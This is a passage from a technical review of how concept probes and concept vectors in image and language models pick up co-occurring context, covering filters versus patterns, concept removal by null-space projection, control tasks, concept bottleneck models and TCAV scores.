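In the second row, the probe can read the dog only imprecisely, so the leash is useful evidence about whether a dog is present. The same effect led the accuracy-only estimator of Funke and colleagues to give the other signal a weight of 0.14. In the third row, leashes are much easier to read than dogs, and the "dog" probe is mostly a leash detector. It ranks a leash without a dog above a dog without a leash 98% of the time. Its overall AUROC is still far higher than that of the true dog direction, so a researcher who used that score to choose between them would choose the wrong one.

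The weights in the third row are the best linear predictor of the label in that dataset, not the result of a fitting error. Fitting the probe on an unlimited number of similar images would give the same weights. Balancing the images would bring the leash weight to zero at any of these noise levels, but the probe would then score poorly if the dog axis were noisy.

### Filters and patterns

Brain imaging researchers had already explained why the two ways of computing a concept vector differ. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguished filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A classifier's weights are a filter, but people often interpret them as a pattern.

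For a single probe with output s = **w**·**a**, the corresponding pattern is

**p** = Σ**w** / Var(s),

which is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the output. With least squares, it points in the same direction as the covariance between the activations and the label. For a yes-or-no label, that is also the direction of the difference of means. All three probes in the table therefore have the same pattern, **u** + 0.8**v**, although their weights range from pure dog to mostly leash.

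Even without co-occurrence, a filter can also give weight to a variable that is unrelated to the label. Suppose one activation value is the sum of a dog signal and the image's brightness, and a second value is brightness alone. Suppose also that dogs are equally common in bright and dark images. Subtracting the second value from the first recovers the dog signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1), and the brightness value gets as much weight as the value containing the dog signal. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may still need age to interpret the blood pressure reading.

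The weight on a suppressor can exceed the weight on the informative measurement. In one of the 2013 paper's examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has only 0.04. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

The weights (1, −1) work very well for detecting dogs but poorly for steering. In that example, the model's dog direction is (1, 0) and its brightness direction is (1, 1). The weights equal two units of the dog direction minus one unit of the brightness direction, so adding them to an activation inserts a dog and also darkens the picture. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly matches the dog direction.

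| Situation | Filter (least-squares weights) | Pattern (difference of means) |
|---|---|---|
| Leash co-occurs with dog, no noise | Correct | Includes the leash |
| Leash co-occurs with dog, noisy activations | Includes the leash, by an amount that depends on the noise | Includes the leash |
| Brightness unrelated to dog, but overlapping in the activations | Includes brightness | Correct |

A simulation by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues resembled the last row. They hid a signal and a stronger, unrelated distractor in 64 channels and compared each method's vector with the signal's true pattern. The estimated patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99, and ordinary classifier weights at 0.44. Two kinds of penalty on large weights raised the weights' correlation only to 0.65 and 0.76. The penalty that gave 0.65 sets most weights to zero, so a short list of weights isn't necessarily easier to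 interpret. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes another drawback of such sparse probes, which is that the choice of which features to keep from a correlated group is arbitrary.

Probe weights and patterns also differ widely in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, fitted 150 probes to activations from two models' written reasoning. Each probe predicted whether copying an activation into a run without written reasoning would produce the correct answer. The patterns were almost identical to the differences of means, with a median cosine of 0.99, but the median cosine between weights and patterns was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Refitting the probes on different subsets of the questions changed the patterns less than the weights.

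Stability is a good reason to use patterns, but a stable pattern can still mix concepts. The vector **u** + 0.8**v** would also be stable, because every sample with the same proportions gives it. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) used pattern vectors as their baseline for photographs of celebrities. Concepts that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", still had similar vectors. They note that fitting each vector separately uses no information about the other concepts. As the dog and leash vectors show, such similarity can arise even if the model represents the concepts separately.

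The 2013 paper acknowledges that patterns also pick up correlated processes, but does not regard this as a failure of interpretation, because those processes are statistically related to the label. This is reasonable when asking which brain areas are active during a task, but it is not enough to justify calling a direction "dog", since leashes are also statistically related to that label. The paper adds that data analysis cannot distinguish a natural correlation from one created by a badly designed experiment.

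### A probe can use the leash with nothing to gain

In the noisy examples, the leash improved the probe's predictions. In the noiseless case, the dog signal alone gave perfect accuracy, and least squares ignored the leash. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class, can use the leash even when the dog signal alone gives perfect accuracy.

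Their result also applies to many ordinary probes. If a straight boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent without a penalty on large weights approaches the maximum-margin solution. Perfect separation is common when activations have thousands of dimensions and the probe dataset has a hundred images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their training images were perfectly separable for all 148 concepts they tested.

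This example uses four kinds of image, measured on axes centred at zero. Some dogs are easy to recognise and others are faint, and some images without dogs look slightly like dogs. The last two columns give the distance from the boundary for a probe that uses only the dog axis and for one that weights both axes equally.

| Image | Dog axis | Leash axis | Distance, dog axis only | Distance, equal weights |
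|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint dog, leash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clear dog, no leash | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Slightly dog-like, no leash | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clearly no dog, leash | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify every image correctly, but the smallest distance from an image to the decision boundary is 1 for the first probe and 1.41 for the second. The maximum-margin method selects the second probe because that distance is larger, and so gives the leash as much weight as the dog.

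The general proof follows the same steps, starting from the clean probe, which uses only the concept's own features. If the correlated feature separates the two classes among the examples nearest the probe's boundary, even if it doesn't do so among the rest, tilting the probe slightly towards that feature moves all of those nearest examples further from the boundary. The other examples were already further away, so a slight tilt still increases the margin.

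If the table had 250 images of each kind, dogs and leashes would be independent, but the maximum-margin probe would be the same, because it depends on the examples nearest the boundary and not on how many images there are. Balancing the counts in a probe dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will ignore leashes if all the mismatched images are easy to classify.

### Finding a concept that is not there

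Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when the model does not represent the concept at all. In one task, a version of MultiNLI, the model only had to detect contradictions, and the concept was the presence of a negation word such as "never". They trained a RoBERTa-based model only on examples without negation words, so learning the concept would not have helped it with this task. They then fitted a probe for negation on datasets with different correlations between negation and contradiction.

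The correlation measure κ is the share of examples in which the two labels match. It is 0.5 for independent, evenly split labels and 1 for identical ones, and it would be 0.9 for the thousand photographs. At κ = 0.5, the negation probe had an accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose with κ, although the model had not changed, because the probe was predicting negation from the model's representation of contradiction. The result was the same in an artificial task where the main label was whether a text contained a number word and the concept was the text's length.

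The argument depends on the result at κ = 0.5, because a model can encode a concept it does not need, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense. The balanced probe found no linear trace of negation, so the higher accuracies on correlated data must have come from something else. A researcher with only the correlated dataset would have concluded that the model represented negation.

In another test, where the concept was present, a balanced probe detected it with about 94.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose with κ, so the probe looked more reliable as it came to depend more on the other feature.

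To measure this dependence, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy on mismatched examples) / (a clean probe's accuracy on them)|.

The clean probe is trained on data in which the other concept never varies, such as only images without leashes. If the clean probe classifies 90% of the mismatched examples correctly and the probe under test gets 45% right, then ψ is 0.5. Like any test based on mismatched examples, this one requires someone to have thought of the leash and labelled it.

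*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also varied the correlation between concepts in tests on language models. In one test, the concepts were the past tense and the passive voice. Supervised methods such as probes recovered the concepts far better than unsupervised ones, but their performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

### Removing a concept with a contaminated probe

Researchers sometimes use a probe to delete a concept, either to make a model fairer or to test whether the model uses it. One method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), fits a probe for the concept and subtracts from each activation its component along the probe's weights. It then repeats both steps on what remains, fitting a new probe each time.

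If a probe's weights mix two concepts, deleting its direction affects both. In the second row of the noise table, the leash probe has weights of 0.24 on the dog axis and 0.40 on the leash axis. Before the deletion, a dog raises the reading of a clean classifier that uses only the dog axis by 1, and a leash has no effect. Afterwards, a dog raises the reading by 0.74 and a leash lowers it by 0.44, so the attempt to remove the leash concept has weakened the dog signal and made the classifier depend on leashes.

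Kumar and colleagues proved that this kind of damage occurs in the first step whenever their conditions for a mixed probe hold, and that later steps cannot undo it. They then applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept, so a correct method should have left the classifiers' predictions unchanged. On MultiNLI, repeated deletion reduced accuracy on the main task to chance at every correlation they tested except κ = 0.5. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. On the artificial task, it eventually fell to 50% even with balanced data, and faster when the correlation was stronger.

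Stopping as soon as accuracy on the main task drops is not a safe alternative. On the artificial task with κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped at iteration 27. By then, changing a text's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any deletion.

These results also undermine a test called amnesic probing, which deletes a concept with INLP and treats a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. Accuracy fell in all these experiments even though the model had not used the concept. The fall is therefore hard to interpret unless the probe is known not to have picked up a co-occurring concept.

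A second approach, adversarial removal, trains the network itself so that a probe can no longer predict the concept. But if the main label matches the concept in 90% of examples, a probe can reach 90% accuracy using the main label's features alone, so that accuracy is possible whether removal is complete or partial. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's dependence on negation. In a separate test, adversarial training made a clean classifier start using the concept.

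The theory assumes that the features start out separate and that the representation is fixed. The damage also appears in experiments without some of these assumptions, but those experiments cover only two removal methods. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method that relies on a probe will have similar problems.

### Why control tasks do not catch the leash

The best-known check on probes addresses a different worry, that a probe may memorise its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn the control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined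 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second can memorise so well that its accuracy is little evidence about the model. This is a good reason to use simple probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised control tasks because the best solution to one is pure memorisation, which makes them unlike any real language task.

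Random labels break the activations' link to the concept, but also their link to everything that co-occurs with it. Suppose a control task gives each of the thousand photographs a random label. Any probe trained on those labels would have about 50% accuracy on new images. A leash detector has 90% accuracy on the real labels, so its selectivity would be 40 points, compared with 50 for a perfect dog detector. The leash detector would pass the test easily, because it has learned a general rule without memorising anything.

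Random controls remain common. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) checks concept probes by randomising either the labels or the activations used in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. High selectivity shows that the representation encodes something predictive of the label, but that could be a co-occurring concept rather than the target property.

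Researchers can detect a particular confound with a control designed for it. In the study by Mehrafarin and Konstas, activations from early in the written reasoning were more likely to lead to a correct answer, so a probe might have learned only to recognise an activation's position. To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other relation to the outcome. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had average AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.53 in the two models, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the real probes. Position therefore explains little of the real probes' performance.

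The equivalent for dogs is to shuffle the "dog" labels among the images with leashes, and separately among the images without. Ninety percent of the leash images would still be labeled "dog", so a leash detector would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, and its selectivity would be zero. The test is weaker at catching a probe that partly mixes the two concepts. A probe with weights of 0.40 on dogs and 0.24 on leashes would do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones because it detects dogs, but it would still respond to every leash.

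## How much of an image concept vector is context

The previous section's arithmetic used invented activations with known dog and leash directions. With real photographs, nobody knows a model's true dog direction, so researchers have to estimate indirectly how much of a concept vector is context.

### A probe trained on another probe's mistakes

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They took their concepts from Broden, a collection of images with labels and outlines for the objects in them. They chose 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings, and followed the same steps for each:

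1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without the object until it has wrongly accepted 50 of them.
3. Train a new probe to tell these 50 false positives from the original 50 negatives.
4. Test both probes on 100 images with the object and 100 without.

The false-positive probe is trained without any images labelled "dog", yet such probes detected their concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two kinds of probe produced vectors for the same concept with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a cosine similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

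For some concepts, the false positives support the view that the vector contains context. Images wrongly accepted as "car" tend to show roads and buildings, and the "building" probe seems to rely on sky. Images wrongly accepted as "dog" instead appear to share features of living animals, which is a different kind of error. A horse looks somewhat like a dog whether or not the two appear together, so a "dog" vector that responds to horses may be too broad without containing context. The 74% accuracy reflects both kinds of error.

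### How much similarity the procedure creates by itself

The procedure selects false positives for their high scores on the ordinary vector, so comparing them with typical negatives will tend to recover that vector, whatever it represents.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each activation has 100 independent values with a standard normal distribution, and take any direction as the "concept", even a meaningless one. Images that score more than one standard deviation above the mean along it have an average score of 1.53. Now subtract the mean of 50 random images from the mean of 50 such high scorers. The result is 1.53 along the chosen direction, plus sampling error in the other 99. The error has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04 per dimension, or about 4 in total, so the expected cosine with the original direction is roughly

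1.53 / √(1.53² + 4) = 0.61.

The closeness to 0.62 is a coincidence, since 400 dimensions would give 0.36. But zero is the wrong baseline, and the comparison between "sink" and "toilet" doesn't give a better one because it involves no such selection. The accuracy of the false-positive probe has the same problem. Even if the ordinary vector were a pure dog direction, noise would push some dogless images far along it, and a probe trained on those images would partly recover that direction and so detect dogs.

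Both probes also use the same 50 negatives, so any chance peculiarity of those images shifts both vectors in the same direction. If the vectors were differences of means and the activations were pure noise, the shared negatives alone would produce a cosine of about 0.5 between them.

Missing labels could add more. Suppose 2% of the images without a "dog" label do contain a dog, and the ordinary probe accepts 81% of images with dogs and 19% of those without. About 8% of its apparent false positives, or four of the 50, would actually contain dogs. The 2% is an invented figure, and the paper doesn't estimate how often Broden's labels are missing.

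Repeating the procedure with randomly assigned labels, and with new negatives in the third step, would give a fairer baseline. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report no such control, so the 0.62 doesn't measure how much of a concept vector is context. When they subtracted the component that the "car" vector shares with its false-positive counterpart, synthetic images generated to match the remaining vector showed much less vegetation and road. This suggests that the shared component contains context, although it may also contain some of the car.

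### Replacing the background

Their other tests avoid the selection problem. In one, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the concept. They also compared several kinds of probe, including one trained on object outlines so that its evidence for a concept should come from where the object is. In the table, "position ignored" means the probe gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image. The last column shows how much of the positive evidence for a concept falls inside the object's outline.

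| Probe | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Evidence inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Ordinary, position ignored | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines, position ignored | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of the previous two vectors | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

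When the background changes, the ordinary probe loses most of its advantage over guessing, which would score 50%. This is better evidence of reliance on context than the false-positive vectors, because nobody chose the new backgrounds for their scores. Some of the loss may come from the cutting and pasting, which can make an object harder for ResNet50 to recognise. Also pasting objects onto matching backgrounds, as in the background gap, would help separate this effect from the effect of context. Still, the probe trained on outlines loses only 4 points on the same kind of edited image, while the ordinary probe loses 28.

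The figures in the last column need more caution, because a score of 16% doesn't mean that 84% of the evidence is context. A probe that spread its evidence evenly over the image would score the share of the image that the object fills, which is small for some of these objects. In a late layer, each position also combines information from a large part of the image, so evidence located outside the object's outline can still come from the object.

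A robustness test measured how far an edit to the image moves its activation along the concept vector. If **d** is the change in the activation and **v** is the concept vector with length 1, the score is the average of

1 − |**v**·**d**| / ‖**d**‖,

where ‖**d**‖ is the length of **d**. The score is 1 when the change is at right angles to the vector. The ordinary probe scored 0.989 for mirrored images, 0.982 for greyscale, 0.978 for added noise and 0.938 for new backgrounds. A random direction in so many dimensions would also score close to 1, so the high values mean little, but the order is informative. Replacing the background had the largest effect on the ordinary probe. The probe trained on outlines scored 0.990 on the same test.

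Ignoring position improved accuracy on random backgrounds for every type of probe, and training on outlines improved it more, but no variant got above 61%. More images made the ordinary probes more accurate but didn't change the accuracy of the difference of means, as expected from the leash example.

### The same model, two probe datasets

If concept vectors contain context, changing the context in the probe dataset should change the vectors. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a ResNet18 model that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The paper explained the same model twice, once with the 19,733 ADE20k images in the Broden dataset and once with Broden's 10,103 Pascal images.

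They fitted two vectors for each of 32 reasonably common concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal. The vectors predicted their labels well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling". For "sofa" it was −0.009, although both vectors had an AUROC above 0.9.

Random vectors in this layer's 512 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so the two datasets yielded nearly unrelated directions. Context is probably not the only reason, because these vectors are classifier weights, which tend to be less stable than patterns. Fitting two probes on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much of the disagreement arises within a single dataset, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

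Two other kinds of explanation also changed. One predicts the model's answer from the labelled concepts in each image and lists the concepts with the largest weights.

| Scene predicted by the model | Top concepts using ADE20k | Top concepts using Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
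| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, so "dog" has far more chances to correlate with a prediction in Pascal. The context also differs between the datasets. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room. We therefore can't conclude from the Pascal column that the model uses dogs to recognize corn fields.

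The remaining method names each neuron after the concept whose outlines best match the places where the neuron is active. Of the 123 neurons that received a name from both datasets, the main paper counts 60 with very different names and the supplement counts 69. Neuron 239, for example, was "pool table" in one dataset and "horse" in the other. The supplement argues that these neurons rarely respond to both concepts, because only 7 of the 69 passed the threshold for both. But many of the failing scores are exactly zero, including the one for "pool table" in Pascal, and a dataset with no labelled pool tables would also give a score of zero.

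In the supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimate how much of the model any explanation based on these datasets could capture. They replaced the model's last layer and trained the new one to reproduce the original model's predictions on each probe dataset. It matched them on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. This layer used the model's full features, so an explanation limited to labelled concepts should do no better. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. Such a dataset makes an explanation more relevant to the images the model normally handles, but it also reproduces the correlations in those images.

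### What more images and better labels can fix

*On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) examined the quantity and quality of probe data more broadly, with five types of probe, eight image models and six datasets. With 250 training images, probes already reached an average of 97.3% of their best measured accuracy. Reusing images from the model's own training set made no significant difference.

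These results are useful for planning a probe, but they concern only accuracy, and a leash detector would also reach its best accuracy quickly.

The findings on labels are more relevant to context. The researchers checked labels for 11 features in Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. They counted a feature as present only if it was visible in the photograph. By that standard, 18.2% of the labels were wrong, and 93.4% of the errors marked a feature as present that was not visible. Training on the original labels lowered accuracy by 13.1% in relative terms, while flipping 20% of labels at random lowered it by 9.3%.

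Labeling a concept as present when it isn't visible can add noise and also train a probe to infer the concept from its context. For example, if an image is labeled "yellow belly" but the belly is out of sight, the probe can fit that label only by using something else, such as the head or the branch. CUB is also the standard dataset for models with built-in concepts, so its labels affect them too.

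### Models that predict concepts first

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor turns the image into a list of concepts, such as "yellow belly" and "hooked bill", and a label predictor uses only that list to choose the class. This design is appealing because a person can read the list and correct mistakes in it. But the model learns from the same dataset that defines its concepts, so researchers can't remove a correlation by fitting a new probe on balanced images.

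The design assumes that the model recognises a bird's parts and infers the species from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that species may be easier to recognise than parts. On a precision measure that adjusts for how common each category is, the median CUB concept scored 2.3% and the median species 65.9%. The comparison favours species, because their scores came from a network trained on birds, while each concept had only a linear classifier on general image features. Still, if species are easier to recognise than bill shapes, a model may learn to identify the species first and infer the bill shape from it.

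In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a bird photograph and found that a model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It did so for two of these three concepts even after they removed the whole head. Because one photograph is weak evidence, they also compared accuracy on matched and mismatched images for many pairs of concepts. Accuracy was lower on mismatched images for strongly positively correlated pairs, and lower on matched images for strongly negatively correlated pairs.

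For a controlled test, they generated sets of 10,000 images with two to four solid shapes in each, and varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) appeared together. They then tested models trained on these sets on images without this correlation. Accuracy for the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there were fewer training images. At a correlation of 1, the model had 99.5% accuracy for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere.

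The 43.1% suggests that the model used the torus as a complete substitute for the icosphere. If images contain two, three or four different shapes out of six, with each number equally common, any two given shapes are both present or both absent in about 44% of images. A model that reports an icosphere exactly when it sees a torus would therefore score about 44%.

The model sometimes partly learned both correlated shapes instead of learning only one. When cubes and spheres were perfectly correlated, accuracy was 66.1% for cubes and 78.4% for spheres. A correlation between two shapes could also lower accuracy on a third. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy for cylinders fell to 80.7%. Training a separate model for each shape removed nearly all of that drop, probably because the shared model had never developed features that cubes and cylinders have in common.

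Giving mismatched images more weight in training also helped. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. This only works if the training data contains some mismatched images, and testing on an ordinary test set does not reveal that they are needed. In one case with a correlation of 0.89, standard test accuracy looked fine even though the model had not learned the icosphere properly.

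### Covering up the relevant part

If a model predicts tail colour from the tail, then hiding the tail should change the prediction and hiding the head should not. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this on bird photographs, everyday scenes from COCO, and artificial images of triangles and squares. They blacked out the part of the image showing either the predicted concept or an unrelated one, and measured how much the predicted probability changed.

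| Images | Change when hiding the concept's own region | Change when hiding another concept's region |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which part the researchers hid. Both numbers may be small partly because most birds lack most features, and hiding a part should not change a correct prediction of "absent". However, in a separate test, even large masks over the tail had little effect on confident predictions about tails. Raman and colleagues suggest that the model infers the tail from the head and body, and note that it has to do so for photographs in which the tail isn't visible.

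In the artificial images, where each shape was independent of the others, the model mostly used the right region. This fits the idea that correlations cause the problem in birds, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, size and realism. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides synthetic benchmarks for separating such causes. Researchers can vary properties such as the choice of concepts and label quality to tell whether a failure comes from the data or the architecture.

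A concept predictor can respond to the wrong region even when concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues also searched for the most damaging change to the pixels outside a concept's region. Even with independent shapes and perfect accuracy, these changes moved predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer models. Such extreme pixel patterns are unlikely in ordinary photographs, so the results are stronger evidence that the predictors are fragile than that they learned context.

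Training on more combinations of concepts made predictions less sensitive to the other concepts in an image, in all three datasets. Newer bottleneck designs are harder to judge. The predictions of one design, which represents uncertainty about each concept, changed by only 0.008 when the researchers hid the relevant part of a bird and by 0.007 when they hid another part. This design is less sensitive to irrelevant regions, but it also barely responds to the relevant one.

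A theorem in the same paper explains why high accuracy is compatible with all this. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s of their values are clues to another concept. Each clue is right at least 1 − α of the time and is available in at least a fraction β of images. Then a predictor that never looks for the other concept can have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

With five clues that are each 95% reliable and available in half of all images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 8%. The 0.03 is correct only if the clues occur independently, because five clues that always appear together are no better than one. Bird features tend to occur together by species, so a predictor may have fewer useful clues than the number of labels suggests. However, recognising the species would supply most of the clues at once.

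In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on the species. They generated 38,400 realistic images of birds with one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when asked for such a bird, so the researchers generated two images in parallel, one of the jay and one of a bird that naturally has the feature, and kept the two similar during the early steps. Automatic filters and human checks removed failed images. In their main example, the bottleneck model still predicted a blue crown, along with every other feature in the standard list for blue jays. They found that bottleneck models and vision-language models did not reliably detect the changed features, and concluded that these models infer features from the predicted species. Some of the errors may arise because the images are synthetic, but an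 unfamiliar style alone would not explain a complete match with the blue jay's list.

Concept predictions can also carry information about one another that the labels don't justify. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call this interconcept leakage. They measure how much better the learned concepts predict each other than the true labels do, so real correlations don't count as leakage. One such correlation is between a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread). They state that a model can't leak if its concept predictor is trained separately and outputs only 0 or 1, but such a predictor could still predict "dog" from the leash alone. In the thousand photographs, its "dog" and "leash" predictions would then agree on every image, while the true labels agree on 90%.

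## Scores that say how much a model uses a concept

Once researchers have a vector for a concept, they usually want to know whether the model's answers depend on that concept, and several methods measure this with a single score. All of these methods rely on labelled examples, so a concept that the model ignores can get a high score if it co-occurs in the examples with a concept that the model uses.

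### The TCAV score

The best-known of these scores comes from Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose the class is "zebra" and the concept is "striped". For each zebra image, the method asks whether a tiny step along the "striped" vector would raise the network's output for "zebra". The sensitivity for one image is

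S = **g**·**v**,

where **v** is the concept vector and **g** is the gradient, which lists how fast the class output rises with each activation value. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. A score near 1 means that the concept raises the output for almost every zebra, a score near 0 that it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

Even two random sets of images yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

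Their results suggest that these vectors contain context. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which they relate to the suits and ties a CEO may wear. They recommend such rankings for revealing biases in the example images. Context may also explain their finding that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". The network may respond to women, or the "female" vector may contain something else that aprons and pictures of women share.

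They also tested TCAV in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the caption was correct, and trained four networks. A network that still recognised cabs without captions must have learned from the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed how well the networks did without captions. However, the images used to find the caption vectors showed a caption on randomly shuffled pixels, so a "cab" caption never appeared with a recognisable cab. The experiment therefore shows that TCAV can work when the caption and the object don't appear together in the concept images.

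### Why the leash scores 100%

In the earlier example, a layer represents dogs along **u** and leashes along **v**, at right angles. Suppose the output for "dog" is the activation's component along **u**, so leashes don't affect it. The gradient is then **u** for every image.

In the thousand photographs, the difference of means gives a leash vector of **v** + 0.8**u**. The sensitivity is

S = **u**·(**v** + 0.8**u**) = 0.8.

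This is positive for every image, so the leash's TCAV score is 100%, the same as the dog's. Because the score depends only on the sign, **v** + 0.01**u** would also score 100%. A vector made from a probe's weights has the same problem whenever noise leads the probe to use the dog signal.

The significance test doesn't catch this error, because every refit on similar photographs gives a sensitivity of about 0.8. It can also give a false positive because of chance in sampling. Suppose dogs and leashes are independent, but the 50 leash images happen to include 28 dogs instead of 25. Nicolson and colleagues explain that the refits change the negative images but reuse the positive ones. A fresh set of 50 negatives has fewer than 28 dogs about 76% of the time, and the leash scores 100% in each of those refits. The average is 0.76, which over 500 refits is clearly different from 0.5.

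In this example the layer feeds directly into a linear output, so a single vector's score can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers for that reason. Earlier in a network, the gradient varies between images, so intermediate scores are possible, but the score for a leash vector that contains **u** still reflects the model's sensitivity to dogs.

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) found the same error in a trained network. The network classified images of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. The researchers measured the effect of colour by recolouring the bar in each test image and averaging the change in the output. The effect was zero, so the network had learned to ignore colour, yet colour had a TCAV score of 1.0.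 When the colours were balanced, TCAV gave colour no importance.

They suggest that the correlation probably caused the high score. The arithmetic fits this explanation, because if they fitted the colour vector on images with the same proportions, a difference of means would include 0.8 of the difference between vertical and horizontal.

### Using the size of the effect

TCAV can also give misleading scores when two concepts are independent. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same kind of bars, with colour independent of orientation. The network learned orientation perfectly and was only slightly sensitive to colour, but TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of three layers. This can happen because TCAV counts a tiny sensitivity as much as a large one if its sign is consistent. So a high score for an unused concept is not by itself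 evidence of co-occurrence.

Their alternative measures how much the output changes between a baseline, such as the activation with the concept removed, and the actual activation. This should lower the importance assigned to a concept with a tiny effect, but it helps less with the leash. If both concept vectors are scaled to length 1, the model's sensitivity is 0.78 along the dog vector and 0.62 along the leash vector, even though a leash has no true effect. Schrouff and colleagues tested their measure on datasets without such correlations, so their results don't address this case.

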